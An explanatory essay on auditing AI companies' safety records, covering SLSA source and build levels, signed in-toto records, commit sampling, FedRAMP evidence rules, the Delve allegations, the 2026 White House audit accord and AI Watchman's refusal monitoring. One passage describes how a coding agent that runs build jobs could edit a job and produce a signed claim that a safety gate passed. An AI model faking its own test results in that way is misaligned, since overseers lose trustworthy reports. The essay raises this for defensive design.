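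Many teams also squash each pull request, combining its commits into one before merging. This is usually harmless, since the intermediate versions were never in force. But the combined commit may list a single author even if a person wrote some lines and a coding agent wrote the rest, and it may omit reasons given in the original commit messages.

Sometimes a company has to erase part of the history. For example, the file of nerve-agent requests might contain synthesis details that the law forbids the company to keep. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for protecting software against tampering. Its *Source* allows such removals only to meet legal or privacy requirements, and the organisation must document the process. The organisation should also log each removal, though the log may be private. An auditor who finds a gap should ask for that log before assuming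 misconduct.

### Approvals and the people who can bypass them

A protected branch is a line of development on which the hosting service enforces rules, such as requiring an approval before each merge and refusing any push that rewrites history. With these rules in place, an auditor can be much more confident that the history has not been rewritten, and has a record of approvals that does not depend on what people type in commit messages.

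On GitHub, administrators can bypass branch protection rules unless the project has chosen to apply the rules to them too. Even then, they can switch a rule off, merge a commit and switch the rule on again. The files in the repository will look normal afterwards. The evidence is in GitHub's log of settings changes, which an auditor may not think to request.

SLSA has four levels for source code, and the upper ones deal with this problem:

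| Level | Requirement | What an auditor can then rely on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The organisation uses version control | Each version has a fixed identifier |
| 2 | The hosting system preserves the history and issues a record of each change at the time | When a version arrived, who submitted it and which controls applied |
| 3 | The system enforces the organisation's own rules continuously | The stated rules have covered every change since a known version |
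| 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change | Nobody changed a protected file alone |

"Continuously" here means without any gap. If an administrator turns off the review rule for ten minutes on 9 June and merges one commit, the period of continuous enforcement ends, and a new one begins only after the rule is back on. The company can't claim that the rule covered everything in release 212, and the auditor knows which commit to read first. A company also can't claim anything about versions from before it adopted the controls. If it protects its main branch in December because auditors are coming in January, that protection is not evidence about versions from September.

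An AI reviewer's approval would not count towards Level 4, because SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. The software company where pull requests tripled would have fallen short of this level, because many of those requests had no human review. But SLSA lets an organisation permanently exempt a trusted bot, and one of its examples is Dependabot, which proposes software upgrades. The upgrade to `content-filter==4.0`, with its looser default, could therefore merge without human review even in a repository at Level 4, the highest level.

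An auditor cannot tell from these records whether a reviewer read the change. The timing of an approval can be a clue, since few people can check 150 lines in 40 seconds, but the reviewer may have gone through the change with its author beforehand. There may also have been no second reader, since nearly all the specification files that Agarwal and colleagues studied had a single author.

Version histories also commonly lack the reasons for changes. If the commit message for a lowered threshold is "update config", the auditor can interview the people involved, but by then they know about the newspaper report and may remember the decision as more careful than it was. A team can prevent this by requiring anyone who changes a safety file to state on the pull-request form what the change newly permits and who reassessed the hazard. People will sometimes fill in the form carelessly, but a careless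 answer is still evidence of how they made the decision.

### Signed records of builds and tests

A clean source history is of limited use if the company shipped different code. Attackers once modified the build system of Webmin, a server management tool, to use files that did not match the project's source control, so anyone who audited the repository would have been reading the wrong code.

A signed build record closes this gap. The usual format comes from in-toto, an open-source framework for signed statements about the steps that produce a piece of software. Much simplified, the record for release 212 might be:

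```
product:    assistant-release-212   fingerprint 7c1e...
built from: main repository         commit 91d4...
builder:    hosted build service
signature:  made with the builder's key
```

The auditor computes the fingerprint of the package on the company's servers and compares it with the first line. If the two match and the signature is valid, the package came from commit 91d4, and the auditor can look up SR-014 and the gate's threshold as they stood in that commit. The same format can record a test result, such as that package 7c1e passed the nerve-agent gate, along with the fingerprint of the request file and the number of requests sent. This is much better evidence than a green tick, because the auditor can see that the request file wasn't empty.

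For AI systems, the record has to cover the program, the model's weights, the system prompt and the filter settings. The last three also affect the answers, and the company may load each of them separately when the server starts. Each is a file that can have its own fingerprint, but somebody has to include it in the record. The auditor also needs to know what was running on 20 September, so a fingerprint taken in November helps only if a log shows that nothing changed in between.

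How much a build record proves depends on who could have forged it. SLSA's *Security levels* describes three levels for builds. At the first, a record exists. At the second, a hosted build service generates and signs it, and at the third, that service is hardened against tampering. *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a conference talk, tests for the third level by asking whether an attacker who fully controls a build job could still produce a record that others would trust. The talk lists three common reasons why an attacker could. The signing key may be available inside the job, several jobs may share a machine, or the record may be what the talk calls "decorative", because the people checking it have no way to tie it to the platform that made it.

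A coding agent that runs build jobs is in the same position as the attacker in this test. If it can edit the job and the job can sign, it can produce a signed statement that the gate passed. The key that signs test results should therefore belong to a service that the agent can't modify.

### How many commits to read

A program can search such records for every commit without an approval. But someone has to read a commit to judge whether it lowered a requirement, and an auditor rarely has time to read them all.

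Suppose the company made 1,000 safety-related commits in a year, and 10 of them weakened something without declaring it. The auditor reads 50 at random. The chance that the sample misses all 10 is 950/1000 × 949/999 × … × 941/991, or about 0.60, so the auditor has only about a 40% chance of finding even one. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor has to read about 260 commits.

Even a clean sample can miss many weakened requirements. If an auditor samples 50 of 1,000 commits and finds none that weaken a requirement, as many as 56 of the 1,000 could still do so, at the usual 95% confidence level.

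An auditor can do much better by choosing where to look. A script can flag every commit that changes a threshold, adds a waiver, turns a block into a warning or removes a test. Say it flags 120 commits, which include 8 of the 10 weakenings:

| Commits read | Chance of finding a weakening, drawing from all 1,000 | Drawing from the 120 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 51% |
| 25 | 22% | 86% |
| 50 | 40% | 99% |
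| 120 | 72% | 100% |

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every weakening on sight, but even a careful reader of Sigma's rules sometimes could not. If the auditor recognises two weakenings in three, the chance of finding one in a random sample of 50 drops from 40% to 29%.

Targeted selection can also miss weakenings. The other two might be the edit to the glossary and the upgrade to the content filter, which contain nothing the script looks for. Adding ten random commits from the 880 unflagged ones hardly helps, because they would include at least one of the two only about 2% of the time. It works better to add a single diff against the last properly reviewed version, as long as the diff includes the glossary and the list of software versions. It misses only weakenings that somebody has since reversed, and the flagged commits should include most of those.

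FedRAMP, the US government programme that assesses cloud services for federal use, similarly advises its assessors to use quantitative evidence, including complete sets of automated checks, where it answers the question. It advises them to reserve sampling for cases where a full review is impossible or adds little.

### Compliance evidence that programs can read

Companies that need approval from a regulator or a large customer have traditionally written long documents and collected screenshots. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a structured alternative called OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language. Precision Federal (2026), a vendor, says it replaces a 1,000-page Word document with structured data. The security plan and the assessment results refer to each security control by the same identifier, so a program can list the controls that nobody has assessed. According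 to another vendor, GovDataHosting, new applications under FedRAMP's older process have had to use OSCAL since 30 September 2026.

The newer process, FedRAMP 20x, goes further and requires evidence from the running system. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, the rules for its second pilot, requires providers to run their automated checks at least once every three or seven days, apparently depending on the security level. Providers must treat a breakdown in the checking process itself as a vulnerability, which guards well against vacuous passes. Assessors must evaluate the checks as well as the results, including whether the checks cover every listed part of the service. They may not rely on screenshots or configuration dumps, except to judge the process that produces them.

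FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), part of the rules that took effect in June, likewise tells assessors to examine the measures, including the underlying code where appropriate. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) asks providers to make changes by redeploying version-controlled files instead of editing live systems, "wherever reasonable". A provider that follows this rule makes the auditor's fifth claim much easier to check.

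The pilot ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and was small, with 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP (2026) reports that reviews went faster when the provider had defined what counts as a failure and when the assessor had read the code of the checks. But even with more automation, assessors were unsure how deeply they had to test, how much they had to cover, and how much evidence was enough.

The deeper objection to automated evidence is that it can be complete and still irrelevant. Suppose the company's dashboard has signed results showing that the nerve-agent gate passed every day of the year. If nobody added requests about precursors after the chemist's edit, those results don't address the newspaper's question. FedRAMP's indicators have the same limit for AI safety. They cover things like logging, access and backups, so a service could satisfy all of them while its assistant explained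 how to make a nerve agent. Supporters can fairly answer that irrelevant evidence was common in the Word documents too, and that a reader can at least inspect an automated check to see what it tests, though this helps only if somebody does.

The best-known alleged failure of compliance automation suggests that often nobody checks the evidence. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that promised to get companies through security audits quickly, of faking compliance for hundreds of customers. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) also accuses the company of lying when confronted, so the company evidently disputed the charge. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the allegations as fabricated evidence for two common security certifications and audit firms that approved reports without real testing. ComplianceHub.Wiki adds that the investigation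 examined nearly 500 leaked draft reports and found them essentially identical.

These are allegations, and identical wording is weaker evidence than it seems, because honest auditors also use templates and many start-ups have nearly the same cloud set-up. If the allegations are true, better file formats or signatures would not have helped. A signature on a fabricated result proves only who signed it. On this account, the people who were supposed to check the evidence were not independent. IANS points out that the customers who relied on the certificates may bear the liability.

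### Outside audits of AI developers

Independence will soon matter for the largest AI developers. In September 2026, they signed an accord with the White House. Duball describes it in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. On 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and a committee of independent board members should also have met by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline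 for finishing their work.

An auditor needs a text to audit against, but under the deadlines a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standard for the controls. The auditor could spend that month helping to write a good standard, but would then be judging its own advice. FedRAMP handles a similar conflict by letting assessors give advice unless it might compromise their objectivity.

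The purpose of the audits is also unclear. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, assigns the internal team and the auditor to "monitor model safety". That could mean testing models, reading policies or checking that the company follows its own procedures. An auditor checking procedures could check the six claims for a sample of releases, but only with access to the hosting service's logs, the build records and the stored test results. A company could keep its pledge to hire an auditor while giving that auditor only a copy of its safety framework and a set of slides.

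Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it would gain from a rule requiring accreditation. It is still a good question, given what allegedly happened with Delve, where the companies under audit had a strong incentive to prefer the quickest auditor.

### Inferring policy changes from a model's answers

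People without access to a company's records can still look for unannounced changes to its models by repeating the same test over time. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a public system that does this with 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics. About every two weeks, it asks each model to repeat the text of each page and records how often the model refuses. It uses a fixed version of each page, so later edits to Wikipedia can't affect the results.

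In the summer of 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, which fits OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 would refuse less. Other changes came without an announcement. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's rose soon afterwards.

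The percentages make these changes look larger than they are. The system keeps at most ten pages per topic, so the rise for Israel means no more than four additional refusals. GPT-4.1 is also inconsistent. In 173 cases, more than 5% of the total, it repeated a page at some points in the study and refused the same page at others. With 421 topics, a few will jump by chance.

Dai and colleagues therefore tested four pages 100 times each on GPT-4.1. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated control page. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating it in other ways the other 12 times. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though it had never refused that page in the regular rounds. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably did increase. That seems right, but the repeated runs all came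 after the jump, so the comparison with earlier behaviour still depends on single runs. Keeping 100 runs of a few dozen pages from every round would give later investigators a proper baseline.

An auditor's test method also has to stay constant, so it needs version control as much as the company's does. In mid-August, the researchers began to shorten long pages and try again when a model refused because of length, which lowers later refusal rates. They also detect refusals with a list of phrases drawn from each model's first round, so if an update makes a model refuse in new words, refusals could appear to fall when they haven't.

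Even when behaviour has really changed, an auditor can't tell why from the change alone. The abortion refusals appeared in the week that Texas passed a bill on abortion medication, but Dai and colleagues call any connection speculation. A retrained model, a new filter or a mistake in a setting could look the same from outside. OpenAI made a mistake of the last kind when it accidentally shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time.

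For safety requirements, the interesting change would usually be the opposite one, where a model starts answering requests it used to refuse. AI Watchman isn't designed to find that, because almost nothing on Wikipedia is dangerous. A similar system with dangerous requests would need thousands of them to detect a small drop in a high refusal rate. It would also have to keep most of the requests secret, or a company could train its model on them.

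Outside tests are most informative when an auditor can match their dates against the company's own records. If a model's answers change in the last week of August and the repository has a commit from that week loosening a filter, the auditor knows what to ask about and whom to ask. If there is no such commit, the company may have changed something outside the repository, as xAI did with Grok's prompt, and the auditor should ask for the deployment log.
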